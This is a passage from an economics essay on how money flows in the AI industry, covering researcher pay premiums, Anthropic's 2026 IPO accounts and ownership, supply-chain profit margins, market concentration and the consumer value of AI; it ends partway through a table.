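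Labs may also be racing for a prize far larger than their current budgets. Epoch AI suggests that automating large parts of human work could be worth tens of trillions of dollars a year to the winner. Even if the prize were a one-off $1 trillion, a researcher who raised a lab's chance of winning by a tenth of a percentage point would be worth $1 billion. On this view, even the $100 million packages Meta was reportedly offering could look cheap. But no one can check the size of the prize or the change in the odds, so this argument can justify almost any salary.

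Finally, employers may be paying too much. When several labs have to guess what a researcher is worth, the winner tends to be one that guessed too high, which economists call the winner's curse. Suppose a researcher is worth $90 million a year and three labs guess $40 million, $100 million and $130 million. The average guess is right, but the lab that guessed $130 million wins by offering just over $100 million and loses just over $10 million a year.

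Overpaying by a few employers can also raise pay at the others. In Gabaix and Landier's model, if 10% of firms want to pay their executives twice as much as similar firms do, pay doubles everywhere. Those firms compete for talent as if they were much larger, so the others have to raise pay to keep their executives, and the first firms then raise theirs again to stay ahead. If 10% of firms instead want to pay half as much, pay falls by only 9%. Firms can also overpay by underestimating the cost of shares. If every firm treated a dollar of its own stock as costing it 50 cents, pay would double, and even a firm that knew the true cost would have to match the increase to keep its executives. The model covers chief executives, and the size of these effects is unmeasured even for them. But AI companies also pay largely in shares and compete for a small pool of people.

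The explanations lead to different predictions about what would happen if labs spent less on compute or if a leading lab's current methods became public.

| Explanation | If compute spending falls | If current methods become public |
|---|---|---|
| Small edge in a large market | The premium for the best falls at least in proportion | Little change |
| Tenfold ability | All pay falls, but the ratio between the best and the rest holds | Little change |
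| Knowledge of rivals' methods | The premium falls, because each method saves less | The premium disappears |
| Team leadership | Leaders' pay falls with their teams' budgets | Little change |
| Race for a large prize | Pay holds up if the prize still looks as large | Pay may rise, because the race is closer |
| Overpaying | Pay falls sharply if the most eager bidders drop out | Little change |

Most of the explanations would still hold after a single leak, because labs hire people mainly for their next idea. But if every new method became public as soon as a lab found it, most of the pay premiums would shrink, because a lab could use a rival's discovery without hiring the person who made it, and no lead would last.

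Executive pay fell by more than firm value in 2007–2009, which gives some support to the first row of the table. This evidence is indirect, because boards were also under political pressure during the crisis. A more direct test for AI would compare equally able researchers from leading and lagging labs when they change jobs. If those from leading labs got much larger offers, and the gap shrank as their knowledge went out of date, then part of their extra pay was for knowing their old lab's secrets.

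### When private pay exceeds social value

Hiring a star researcher can be a sound investment for a lab and still be a poor use of talent for society. Suppose two labs split $1 billion of yearly profit equally, and a star paid $45 million a year can move $100 million of it from one lab to the other without making the product any better for users. If only one lab hires a star, it gains $55 million and its rival loses $100 million. If both hire one, they split the $1 billion equally again, but each is $45 million worse off than if neither had hired. Neither lab gains by stopping alone, because it would lose $100 million to save $45 million.

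The $90 million has gone from the labs' owners to the two researchers, so society isn't poorer by that amount. Society loses the compute they used and whatever else they would have done. If each would have produced $5 million of value in another job, the loss is $10 million plus the compute. Epoch AI compares this possibility to high-frequency trading, in which firms spend huge sums to complete trades slightly sooner than their rivals, with almost no benefit to anyone else.

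Secrecy can add to the waste. If two labs each spend $200 million on the same failed experiment because neither shares its results, society spends $400 million to get one result.

Pay can also fall short of social value. In the $10 billion example, A's 3% improvement saved the employer the equivalent of $300 million in compute, and A earned $45 million. If the method spread to the rival, it would be worth another $120 million there, and A would receive none of it. The total benefit of $420 million would be more than nine times A's pay.

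Whether a researcher's work creates new gains or mostly shifts customers between labs depends on what the researcher does. Finding a way to train an equally capable model with less compute saves chips and electricity, whichever lab does it. Releasing a model three weeks before a rival releases a similar one mostly moves customers from one lab to another, although users get the better model three weeks sooner.

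## How AI companies divide their money among chips, staff and owners

Competition between labs can explain why a few researchers earn tens of millions of dollars, but it doesn't explain as well why a lab might also pay its recruiters and accountants more than other companies do. One explanation is rent sharing, in which a firm passes part of its rents to its workers as higher pay.

### Rent sharing and market pay

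Suppose an accountant can earn $100,000 a year at any company in San Francisco. A lab launches a very profitable product and raises its accountants' pay to $130,000, although other employers still offer $100,000. The extra $30,000 is shared rent. Researcher A in the earlier example, by contrast, earned $45 million because a rival lab would have paid almost that much. That was the market price for a scarce person, and A's employer would have had to pay it even in a year without profits.

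A firm might share rents with its staff because experienced people are expensive to replace, or because people work harder and stay longer when they think the split is fair. At an AI lab, shared rent is hard to distinguish from market pay because a successful product also makes rivals more eager to hire the people who built it. The clearest evidence of rent sharing comes from events that make one firm richer without much changing its workers' prospects elsewhere.

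*Who Profits from Patents?* (Kline, Petkova and colleagues, 2019) linked American patent applications to the tax records of firms and their workers. It compared firms whose application the patent office initially allowed with similar firms whose application it initially refused. Most patents are worth little, so the study focused on applications that looked valuable in advance. Workers received about 30 cents of every extra dollar of surplus that such a patent brought in. A patent that added $1 million a year in surplus would raise workers' total pay by about $300,000 and leave about $700,000 for the owners.

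Workers who had been at the firm since the year of the application captured roughly twice as large a share. Most of the gains went to men and to workers in the top half of the pay distribution, who also became less likely to leave. Kline and colleagues concluded that senior workers capture rents because they are the hardest to replace.

Inventors may get only a small share of the gains from their inventions. *On the Returns to Invention within Firms* (Aghion, Akcigit and colleagues, 2018) combined Finnish data on incomes, firms and patents from 1988 to 2012. Inventors received 8% of the total private gain from an invention, entrepreneurs over 44% and blue-collar workers about 26%, which leaves about 22% for white-collar workers. Part of the entrepreneurs' share made up for money they had lost before the patent application. The shares are for whole groups, so each inventor can still receive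 more than each blue-collar worker. If two inventors split $8 of every $100 and 50 blue-collar workers split $26, each inventor gets $4 and each blue-collar worker about 50 cents.

Probably few of the firms in either study had rivals offering millions for their inventors, so the percentages may not apply to AI labs. Labs also pay much more in shares.

### Where Anthropic's revenue goes

Anthropic published detailed accounts in October 2026, as companies must before selling shares to the public, and added its third-quarter results a week later. The table gives the main figures in billions of dollars. They come from the company's filings, as reported in Sacra's *Anthropic*, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) and 杨's *Anthropic 人力成本曝光* (2026). Other operating costs and first-half staff costs are what remains after subtracting the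 reported items.

| $ billion, 2026 | January–June | July–September | Nine months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 16.3 | 17.0 | 33.2 |
| Compute and infrastructure | 8.9 | 9.9 | 18.8 |
| Staff, including pay in shares | 3.1 | 1.7 | 4.8 |
| Other operating costs | 4.9 | 6.0 | 10.9 |
| Operating loss | 0.7 | 0.6 | 1.3 |

For every $100 that customers paid over the nine months, Anthropic spent about $57 on compute, $14 on staff and $33 on everything else, or $104 in all. The third quarter would have been profitable without two unusual expenses, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Anthropic rented $5.0 billion of compute at short notice, which costs much more than capacity under long contracts, and recorded $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations.

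Staff are expensive individually but a small part of total spending. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, each costing more than $100,000 a month, yet it spent nearly $6 on compute for every $1 on staff. According to 杨, staff cost more than twice the company's revenue in 2023. Staff costs have since fallen to about 15% of revenue because revenue grew far faster than headcount, which rose fivefold between the end of 2024 and September 2026.

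About $1.1 billion of the $1.7 billion staff bill for the third quarter was pay in shares. Anthropic also published a first-half adjusted operating profit of $1.6 billion, which leaves out share-based pay and non-cash donations (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). Paying people in shares uses no cash, but every new share leaves the existing owners with a smaller fraction of the company.

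Compute suppliers have a firmer claim on future revenue than the owners do. Anthropic has signed about $895 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, of which $69.8 billion is due within a year of September 2026. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, found that about 70% by value of an earlier $630 billion list of contracts was non-cancellable. Owners get whatever is left after these bills, so they gain most if revenue rises and lose most if it falls. If revenue over the nine months had been 20% lower and costs the same, the operating loss would have been $7.9 billion instead of $1.3 billion.

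Some suppliers also own shares in the AI companies they sell to. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue in the first half came through online marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026). These companies collect a fee on the sales, sell Anthropic compute, hold shares in it and have AI products that compete with Claude. Similarly, close to half of the $34 billion of costs in one OpenAI income statement went to Microsoft, a major investor, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors). The suppliers' profit from this money depends on their own costs.

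### The $80.7 billion loss

Anthropic's net loss for the first half of 2026 was $80.7 billion, about five times its revenue, although its operating loss was only $0.7 billion. Most of the difference, $72.4 billion, came from revaluing convertible notes and similar funding contracts that later turn into shares.

A rising share price can cause a company to record a loss on a convertible note. Suppose an investor lends a company $100 through a note that converts into ten shares, then worth $10 each. If the share price rises to $25, the note is worth $250, and the company records a loss of $150. The company pays no cash and still owes only the ten shares it promised. But if it had waited and raised the $100 at $25 a share, it would have issued only four shares. The six extra shares are worth $150, which the investor gains at the other owners' expense.

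Amazon holds notes that convert into a fixed 1.84 billion Anthropic shares. Anthropic had expected to sell its shares for between $70 and $78, but the final price was $83. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) calculated in *Anthropic, Adding it Up* that Amazon's claim was worth $136.2 billion at the $74 midpoint of that range and $152.8 billion at the final price. The $9 difference added $16.6 billion to Amazon's claim and cost Anthropic no cash.

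The pattern continued in the third quarter, when revaluations made up $21.9 billion of a $23.3 billion net loss. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, treats the notes as effectively converted already and calls the company profitable, citing its positive cash flow. Operations brought in $6.6 billion of cash over the nine months, but that figure makes the business look slightly better than it is because so much of the staff's pay was in shares. Critics of Anthropic's finances worry more about the compute commitments than about the notes.

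### Who owns the company after the listing

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The offer price was $83, and trading opened at $111.50, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The shares closed that day at $97.17 and fell to about $85 the next afternoon. The sale raised $81.3 billion, which rose to about $93.5 billion after the banks bought additional shares.

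These were the largest known stakes at about $85 a share. The figures for Amazon, Google, the founders and Iconiq come from *Here’s who’s getting the richest from Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

| Holder | Value |
|---|---|
| Amazon and Google | $316 billion together |
| Staff, in options and share awards | About $240 billion together |
| Seven founders | $142 billion together, about $20 billion each |
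| Iconiq, an investment firm | Over $26 billion |

The staff figure is based on prospectus data in Cameron (2026), *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*. Employees held about 1.8 billion options to buy shares at an average of $2.91, and over 1.1 billion other share awards. Staff do not yet fully own all of these.

News reports valued the company at $1.5 trillion at the offer price but only $1.27 trillion at the higher closing price, apparently because they counted different shares. The first figure implies about 18 billion shares, probably including those that options and notes would convert into, and the second implies about 13 billion. On the larger count, the staff's options and awards come to about 16% of the company.

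Owning shares in Anthropic is also different from controlling it. The founders hold a special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters but no right to money, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). A separate trust can generally choose the majority of the board. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic equity, though the pledge is not legally binding.

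### Founders, early staff and late joiners

Before trading began, employees' holdings were worth an estimated $232 billion at the offer price, or about $44 million for each of the 5,300 staff, according to *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee* (Fore, 2026). This average is a poor guide to what a typical employee held. Cameron cites estimates from the website Hill.com that up to 2,800 people held more than $10 million, including 600 early employees with more than $100 million, and that nearly everyone held more than $1 million. CNBC estimated that at least 400 people held more than $100 million.

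If 2,800 staff hold more than $10 million each, the other 2,500 together hold at most $25 billion, or 11% of the $232 billion. The median employee would then have a little over $10 million, less than a quarter of the $44 million average. These results are rough because they rest on estimates. The estimates also include former employees, so the average for current staff is probably lower.

If nearly every employee is a millionaire, people in sales, law and recruiting have gained as well as researchers. Joining date also seems to matter a great deal, much as the American patent study found larger gains for workers who were already at the firm when it applied for a patent.

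Most of this wealth isn't rent sharing as the patent study describes it, though. Workers in that study got higher pay after their firm had become richer, whereas Anthropic's early staff accepted shares as part of their pay when the shares were worth little, and then gained as owners. This is also why the accounts show staff receiving much less. The $4.8 billion staff bill for nine months counts shares at an estimated value, while the $232 billion is what investors were willing to pay for those holdings in November.

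### What a grant ends up being worth

Suppose Anthropic had granted four people $1 million of shares each on different dates, at the prices outside investors were then paying. The table uses valuations from Sacra and the $1.5 trillion valuation at the offer price.

| Date of grant | Company valuation | Grant's value at the offer price |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | $61.5 billion | $24 million |
| September 2025 | $183 billion | $8.2 million |
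| February 2026 | $380 billion | $3.9 million |
| May 2026 | $965 billion | $1.6 million |

The true amounts would be somewhat lower because Anthropic issued new shares in between. Still, the person who joined in March 2025 ends up with about 15 times as much as the person who joined 14 months later on the same stated pay. Neither side could have known this when they agreed on the package, so a grant's stated value shows what the employer offered but is a poor guide to what the employee will eventually get.

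Stock pay can also lose value. A $1 million grant made at the closing price on 19 November would have been worth about $875,000 the next afternoon. An option to buy shares at $97.17 would have had no immediate value, because anyone could buy them for $85, though it could regain value if the price recovered.

Staff also cannot sell all their stock at once. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% on the first day of trading and another 35% after Anthropic reports its 2026 earnings, according to Fore. Someone with $10 million of shares at the offer price could have sold about $1 million of them immediately, and the value of the rest depends on what investors think of Anthropic months later. Gerry Tsoukalas, a professor at Oxford's business school, told Newsweek that the valuation assumes the company "wins at absolutely everything". The founders each sold about $280 million of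 shares in the offering itself, less than 2% of their holdings.

### Selling shares before a listing

In an October 2025 tender offer, about 600 current and former OpenAI staff sold $6.6 billion of shares at a $500 billion valuation, receiving an average of about $11 million each. The money came from outside investors rather than from OpenAI.

OpenAI gives out more stock relative to its revenue than Anthropic does. Its 2025 stock awards, the $1.5 million per employee mentioned earlier, came to 46% of revenue. Anthropic's share-based pay in the third quarter of 2026 was about 6% of revenue, or roughly $830,000 per employee at a yearly rate. The gap comes partly from OpenAI's higher stock pay per person and partly from its lower revenue per employee, which works out to about $3.3 million, against $6.6 million at Anthropic. Anthropic's figure is also more recent.

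Anthropic launched its own tender offer in February 2026, for $5 billion to $6 billion of shares at a valuation of about $350 billion, according to Sacra. Nine months later, the offer price valued the company at more than four times as much. An employee who sold $1 million of shares in February gave up roughly $3 million of further gains, but the sale also protected them against a fall in the share price.

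### When a buyer hires only the leaders

In an ordinary takeover, the buyer purchases the whole company, so employees who own shares normally get paid alongside the founders. Large technology companies have increasingly chosen instead to hire a start-up's leaders and some of its researchers, and to pay for a licence to use its technology. The start-up continues to exist without them. Its other employees may own shares in a company that has lost most of its prospects, and whether they receive any of the licence fee depends on what the company decides to do with it.

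In July 2025, Google agreed to pay about $2.4 billion in a deal with Windsurf, a start-up that made an AI coding tool. Google hired the chief executive Varun Mohan, the co-founder Douglas Chen and some of the research staff, and took a non-exclusive licence to the technology, but did not buy the company. TechCrunch later reported that about half of the money went to Windsurf's investors and the other half to pay packages for the roughly 40 people Google hired. That would average $30 million each, with the two founders receiving a large part of the total.

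More than 200 employees stayed behind. Three days after the Google deal, another AI coding company, Cognition, bought what was left of Windsurf. Cognition promised that every remaining employee would share in the proceeds. It also waived the minimum period that new staff must normally work before they own any shares, and let everyone keep the shares they had earned so far. It did not publish how much each person received. Within a month, according to press reports, Cognition had laid off about 30 of these employees and offered the rest nine months' salary to leave.

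## Which companies in the AI supply chain keep the profits

Anthropic spent about $57 of every $100 of revenue on compute, but its suppliers did not keep all of that as profit. How much a supplier keeps depends on its costs and its market power, meaning its ability to charge more than its costs without losing customers.

Suppose a chip costs $10,000 to make and sells for $40,000. The gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, is 75%. If another company could make an equally good chip, competition would push the price down until it covered little more than production, research and a normal return for investors. If the price stays at $40,000, customers probably have no good alternative, though part of the margin may be paying for earlier research.

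### Profits at each layer

The table follows the supply chain from chips to labs. Operating profit is revenue minus the costs of production, research, sales and administration, before interest and tax.

| Layer | Company and period | Revenue | Operating profit | Profit per $100 of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, quarter to 25 October 2026 | $115.8bn | $77.5bn | $67 |
| Memory chips | SK hynix, July–September 2026 | $78.8bn | $62.8bn | $80 |
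| Chip manufacture | TSMC, July–September 2026 | $46.7bn | $27.4bn | $59 |
| Cloud | Amazon Web Services, July–September 2026 | $46.0bn | $17.8bn | $39 |
| Frontier lab | Anthropic, July–September 2026 | $17.0bn | −$0.6bn | −$3 |
| Frontier lab | OpenAI, 2025 | $13.1bn | about −$21bn | about −$160 |

Adding up the revenue column would count the same money several times, because part of what a lab pays a cloud company goes on to Nvidia, and part of that goes on to TSMC and SK hynix.

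Nvidia designs most of the chips that train and run AI models. In its results, data centres brought in 93% of revenue. Its gross margin was 74.8%, while research and other operating expenses took only about $8 of every $100 of sales, so the cost of research explains little of that margin.

TSMC, a Taiwanese company, manufactures chips that others design. Its operating margin in the third quarter was 58.7% (박, 2026, *TSMC, 3분기 순이익 68.7% 증가…6분기 연속 사상 최대*). Some of its profit is the ordinary return that investors need on the money it puts into its very expensive factories. It spent $13.8 billion on equipment and other long-lived assets in the same quarter (Nordqvist, 2026, *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*).

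The South Korean company SK hynix had the highest margin. It makes memory chips, including high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits next to an AI processor. Its revenue rose 328% in a year and its operating profit rose 632% (Nam, 2026, *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*). These growth rates imply that costs rose only about 60%, so most of the revenue increase came from higher prices and more valuable products. The company expects the memory shortage to last through 2030.

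Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing power to other companies, earned $17.77 billion on sales of $45.98 billion, according to Xinhua's *Amazon Q3 net sales rise 12 pct, net income declines* (2026). That is a margin of 39%, compared with about 7% in the rest of Amazon.

The OpenAI figures come from leaked accounts that Rolfes (2026) describes in *OpenAI*, an analyst note from the data company PitchBook. About $13 billion of the loss involved no cash. OpenAI's $17.2 billion in payments to Microsoft alone exceeded its revenue.

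Profits are hardest to measure among application makers, which build products on the labs' models. Many of these companies are private and publish no accounts, and large software companies rarely report their AI products separately. An application maker pays a lab each time a customer uses the model, so it profits only if its product adds something that customers can't get from the lab directly.

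None of these margins comes only from AI. Smartphone chips brought in 21% of TSMC's revenue, for example, and AWS was already large and profitable before the AI boom.

### How a scarce layer takes its neighbours' profits

Suppose users will pay $100 for a task done by an AI application. Providing it costs $20 for chips, $10 for cloud services, $10 for the lab's work and $5 for the application maker's. That leaves $55 of profit to divide. If there are many clouds, labs and application makers but only one chip designer, competition keeps the prices of the other three groups at cost. The chip designer can then raise its price from $20 to $75 without pushing the total above $100, and it takes the whole $55.

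Now a second designer arrives whose chips cost $30 to make. The first designer can no longer charge more than $30, so its profit falls to $10. The task sells for $55, and users gain the other $45.

When one monopoly sells to another, the two can earn less in total than a single company doing both jobs, while users pay more. Suppose 100 people would use an AI service if it were free, and each $1 added to the price loses one of them. The chips needed to serve each user cost $20 to make, and there are no other costs. A single company that makes both the chips and the model would charge $60, serve 40 people and earn $1,600. If separate monopolies control the chips and the model, the chip company charges the lab $60 per user and the lab charges users $80. Only 20 people buy, so the chip company earns $800 and the lab earns $400. Economists call this double marginalisation, and Joseph Spengler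 described it in 1950.

Buyers therefore have reason to make their own chips, both to avoid paying the supplier's margin and to sell more. Amazon plans to sell Trainium, a chip it designs, outside its own cloud by the end of 2027, according to *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍, 2026).

A common measure of how few rivals a layer has is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which squares each firm's percentage share of the market and adds the results. Four equal firms score 2,500 and a monopoly scores 10,000. American competition authorities treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calculated or collected the index for each layer:

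| Layer | Largest supplier or suppliers | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier models | One firm with 19% | About 1,150 |
| Cloud | Three firms with 63% together | 1,410 |
| High-bandwidth memory | One firm with about 57% | 4,174 |
| Advanced packaging, which joins processor and memory | TSMC with 90% | 8,100 |
| Machines that print the most advanced chips | ASML with 100% | About 10,000 |

AI processors don't appear because only the leading firm's share, about 86%, was available. That share alone puts the index above 7,300.

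Profits broadly follow this pattern, with the labs earning the least and the chip companies the most. But SK hynix has two rivals in high-bandwidth memory and still earns a higher margin than TSMC, which has hardly any competition in advanced packaging. A shortage can give three firms as much pricing power as one, because none of them needs to cut its price to sell everything it makes.

The shortage may also be moving profit from Nvidia to its suppliers. Nvidia expects its gross margin to slip to between 71% and 72% next quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). The drop would reduce its gross profit by about $4 billion on expected sales of $130 billion. Higher memory prices are a plausible cause, though new products also tend to cost more to make at first.

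A supplier's price matters more to its customers when it makes up a larger share of their costs. Compute was about 54% of Anthropic's operating costs over nine months of 2026, so a 10% rise in the price of compute would raise those costs by about 5.4%. Gallium, a metal used in chips, is such a small part of a chip's cost that doubling its price would barely change the total. But no one could make the chip without it, and China produces about 99% of the primary supply. Akimitsu concludes that the danger with such minerals is losing the supply rather than paying more for it.

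### Will the labs become a monopoly?

The labs are now the least profitable layer in the table, yet many economists worry about their market power. Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra argued in 2025 that economies of scale in compute, data and talent tend to concentrate the market for frontier models in a few firms. Their main reason is that a model costs a lot to develop but little to provide to each additional user.

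Suppose a model costs $5 billion a year to develop and $20 a year to run for each user. With 10 million users, the average cost is $520 per user. With 100 million it is $70, and with a billion it is $25. At a price of $30 a year, the largest lab would make a profit of $5 billion, while the lab with 100 million users would lose $40 on each of them. In the extreme case, one firm can serve the whole market more cheaply than two, which economists call a natural monopoly. RAND's *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) found that this market has relevant features of a natural monopoly.

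Data and talent can add to a leading lab's advantage. Good training text is becoming scarcer, which favors companies with their own supply. A lab with many users can also learn from how they use its product, and the largest lab can outbid others for researchers. *Beyond Monoliths* (2025) lists rising training costs, scarce data and competition for talent among the forces behind concentration.

Belonging to a larger company also helps a lab. Marciniak points out that a firm with its own cloud platform can reserve scarce chips for itself and put its model into software that millions of people use.

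So far, though, several labs are competing at the frontier. No provider had as much as a fifth of the usage in Akimitsu's data, which come from OpenRouter, a service that sends users' requests to many models. People choose OpenRouter partly because it makes switching easy, and the data leave out everyone who uses a lab's own app or deals with the lab directly, so concentration in the whole market is probably higher than 1,150.

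Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail the best closed models by only a few months. In July 2026 Chinese open-weight models accounted for about 66% of the activity on OpenRouter. A lab that charges far more than the cost of running an open-weight model has to offer something open-weight models can't do yet, and it has only a few months to profit from each lead. The cost of running a model of a given ability has also been falling.

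Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, expects six to eight comparable frontier models to coexist within two or three years, and most companies to use several, even within one application. Amazon would benefit from that outcome because it sells access to many labs' models. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) argues that models are becoming a commodity, like electricity, and that lasting profits will come from other parts of the supply chain.

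The labs' losses fit both views. If two labs have equally good models in the example above, competition pushes the price down towards the $20 running cost, and neither recovers its $5 billion. This could continue for as long as investors are willing to fund the losses, or it could end with the weaker labs closing and the survivors raising prices. The threat of new entrants would then keep prices low only if open-weight developers could still afford to train models close to the frontier. Even then, cheap models would not remove the chip companies' market power, because the models still have to run on chips.

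### When a country buys its AI from abroad

Susan Athey and Fiona Scott Morton (2025) studied how an AI seller's market power affects a country that imports AI. According to Jackson and Kanik, the study's model covers the whole economy, treats AI as an input with a price, and traces how the seller's pricing affects adoption, displaced workers' wages and national welfare. The following example uses invented numbers and is simpler than that model, but it follows the same chain of effects.

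In a hypothetical country, 100 firms each pay one worker $50,000 a year to do a job that AI could do. Running the AI costs its foreign seller $10,000 a year per job. Adapting to the AI costs the 50 best-suited firms up to $20,000 a year each, or $10,000 on average, and the other 50 between $20,000 and $40,000 each.

- Pricing decides adoption. If several sellers compete, the price falls to $10,000 and all 100 firms adopt. A single seller does best by charging $30,000. Only the 50 best-suited firms adopt, and it earns $20,000 on each.
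- Adoption decides how many workers look for new jobs, and so what those jobs pay. Suppose 50 displaced workers find work at $35,000, while 100 of them, competing with one another, get only $32,000.
- National welfare is what the firms save minus what the workers lose. The seller's profit does not count, because it goes abroad.

| Case | Firms that adopt | Firms' gain | Workers' loss | Country's net gain | Foreign seller's profit |
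|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competing sellers | 100 | $2.0m | $1.8m | +$0.2m | $0 |
| One seller, one price | 50 | $0.5m | $0.75m | −$0.25m | $1.0m |
| One seller, a separate price for each firm | 100 | $0 | $1.8m | −$1.8m | $2.0m |

The monopoly price saves 50 workers' jobs, and the workers who still lose theirs suffer smaller losses. The country is still worse off than under competition, because most of the gain from AI goes abroad. The country does worst in the last case, where the seller knows what AI is worth to each firm and can charge just below that. Adoption is then as wide as under competition, but the firms keep almost none of the gain.

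If the single seller in the second case were a domestic company, its $1 million would stay in the country and turn the loss into a gain of $0.75 million. The country would do worse under competition, because some firms would replace workers whose next jobs pay too little for the switch to benefit the country, as in the last case of the $100 task earlier. These results depend heavily on what displaced workers earn in their next jobs. If those jobs were as good as the old ones, competition would be best for the country whoever owned the seller.

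### Large firms among AI's users

AI may also strengthen companies that only use it. Babina and colleagues (2024) measured American firms' investment in AI by counting staff with AI skills on their résumés. Firms that invested more grew faster in sales, employment and market value, and released more new products. As Marciniak notes, the gains went mainly to larger firms, and industries with more AI investment became more concentrated.

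That evidence predates generative AI. Building an AI system in 2015 meant hiring specialists and collecting data, which favoured large firms, whereas a small firm today can rent a frontier model by the month. But the 500 largest American companies spent nearly seven times as much on Bedrock, Amazon's service for using AI models, as they had a year earlier, according to 鲍. This measures their spending on AI, not their gains from it.

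If the largest firms do pull ahead, labour's share of income can fall even when no firm cuts anyone's pay. David Autor and colleagues describe this mechanism in *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms* (2020). Suppose an industry has two firms, each with $100 million of income. One pays out 70% of it as wages, and the other, which is more productive and has higher margins, pays 40%. Together they pay $110 million of $200 million, or 55%. If customers move until the more productive firm has $150 million and the other has $50 million, and each still pays the same percentage, wages fall to $95 million, or 47.5%.

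Autor and colleagues found that concentration had risen in most American sectors since the early 1980s, and that labour's share fell largely because business moved to superstar firms with low labour shares. Nvidia is an extreme case. Even if all its operating expenses were pay, staff would receive only about 11% of the sum of those expenses and its operating profit. This figure excludes staff whose pay counts as a production cost, but it is far below the 53% labour share for American business as a whole.

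Economists disagree about what rising concentration means, since it can result from better firms winning customers rather than from weaker competition. Measured concentration also depends on how researchers define a market. According to Akimitsu's summary, Benkard and colleagues (2026) found that the typical level of concentration in narrowly defined US product markets fell between 1994 and 2019.

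### Current profit and expected profit

Chip companies are already paying large sums to shareholders. Nvidia paid out $28.1 billion in dividends and share buybacks in a single quarter, and SK hynix plans to return about 100 trillion won ($75 billion) for 2026. Their customers are still spending in the expectation of future profit.

Amazon plans to invest $220 billion in 2026, up from $128 billion in 2025, according to *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026). Most of that money is for AI data centres. Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together plan to invest up to another $520 billion, according to figures Fortune published in October 2026.

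These investments reduce a company's cash much faster than they reduce its reported profit. When a cloud company buys $10 billion of chips and expects them to last five years, it deducts only $2 billion a year from its profit, although it has already spent the whole $10 billion. If the chips last only three years, the yearly cost is $3.3 billion and the company has been overstating its profit. Amazon's operating margin reached a record 13.9% in the third quarter of 2026. Over the previous 12 months, its operations brought in $168.3 billion of cash, but its free cash flow, the cash left after investment, was minus $42.4 billion, compared with plus $14.8 billion a year earlier. Newsroom America's *Amazon Posts Record 13.9% Operating Margin as AWS Sales Jump 39%* (2026) attributes the fall to a $94.8 billion increase in purchases of property and equipment, mainly for AI.

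OpenAI's value depends far more on future profits. In July 2026 the company expected to use up about $27 billion of cash in 2026 and $63 billion in 2027. Rolfes estimated that it would not break even until about 2030, including training costs. Investors nevertheless valued it at $852 billion, about 34 times its yearly revenue. Anthropic's $1.27 trillion value at the end of its first trading day also depends on future profits. If investors eventually value it at 25 times its yearly profit, it will need to earn about $51 billion a year to justify that price.

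The chip companies' profits depend on the same expectations, because they last only while customers keep building. The American telecommunications boom shows how quickly such spending can fall. Investment by listed carriers rose from $47 billion in 1995 to $121 billion in 2000, then fell to $49 billion in 2002, and several large companies failed. Demand for the internet kept growing, and the cables laid during the boom later carried the traffic. AI chips lose their value much faster than cables, so a similar crash would leave less behind. But much of today's spending comes from companies with large profits from other businesses, while indebted new carriers paid for much of the telecommunications boom.

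Investors became less confident in the autumn of 2026. Alphabet's shares fell sharply in late October after it reported weaker growth than analysts expected and more than $51 billion of investment in one quarter. Amazon's fell 7% the next evening. On 5 November the Nasdaq index, which contains many technology companies, lost 5.5%, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). Chip shares lost a quarter of their value over October and November, according to the financial site 24/7 Wall St. During this decline, Nvidia reported a record profit, double that of a year earlier, but a chip company's share price depends on the profits investors expect over many years.

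### Who owns the shares

Gains in share prices go mostly to people who were already rich. The Federal Reserve's Distributional Financial Accounts estimate that the richest 1% of American households held about half of all household-owned shares and mutual funds in 2025. The next 9% held more than a third, and the poorer half held about 1%.

If AI adds $1 trillion to the value of those holdings, the top 1%, about 1.3 million households, gain around $370,000 each, while the 67 million households in the poorer half gain about $150 each. Losses from a fall in AI shares are split the same way, so those of autumn 2026 also fell mainly on the rich.

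Owning some shares is much more common than owning many. In the Federal Reserve's 2022 survey of family finances, 58% of American families held shares directly or through funds and retirement accounts. The 2025 figures leave out shares held in workplace pensions, which are spread somewhat more evenly, and those held by foreign investors, who own part of the American companies and much of TSMC and SK hynix.

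## How much of the value goes to users

Company accounts and share prices leave out what AI is worth to its users, most of whom pay nothing. To estimate that value, economists ask users how much they would have to be paid to give up the product.

### Putting a price on a free product

Suppose a chatbot is worth $50 a month to you and a subscription costs $20, so your consumer surplus is $30. If you gave up the chatbot for a month, you would save the $20, so any payment above $30 would leave you better off. Nguyen explains in *What is generative AI worth?* that the smallest payment a user would accept therefore equals their surplus at the current price. Economists call this payment the willingness to accept.

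People find it hard to name such a sum, so researchers usually offer each person one randomly chosen amount and record a yes or no. Collis, in *Measuring the consumer benefits of digital technologies and AI*, gives these results for American users of generative AI:

| Offer for a month without AI | Share who preferred to keep it |
|---|---|
| $1 | 56% |
| $3 | 51% |
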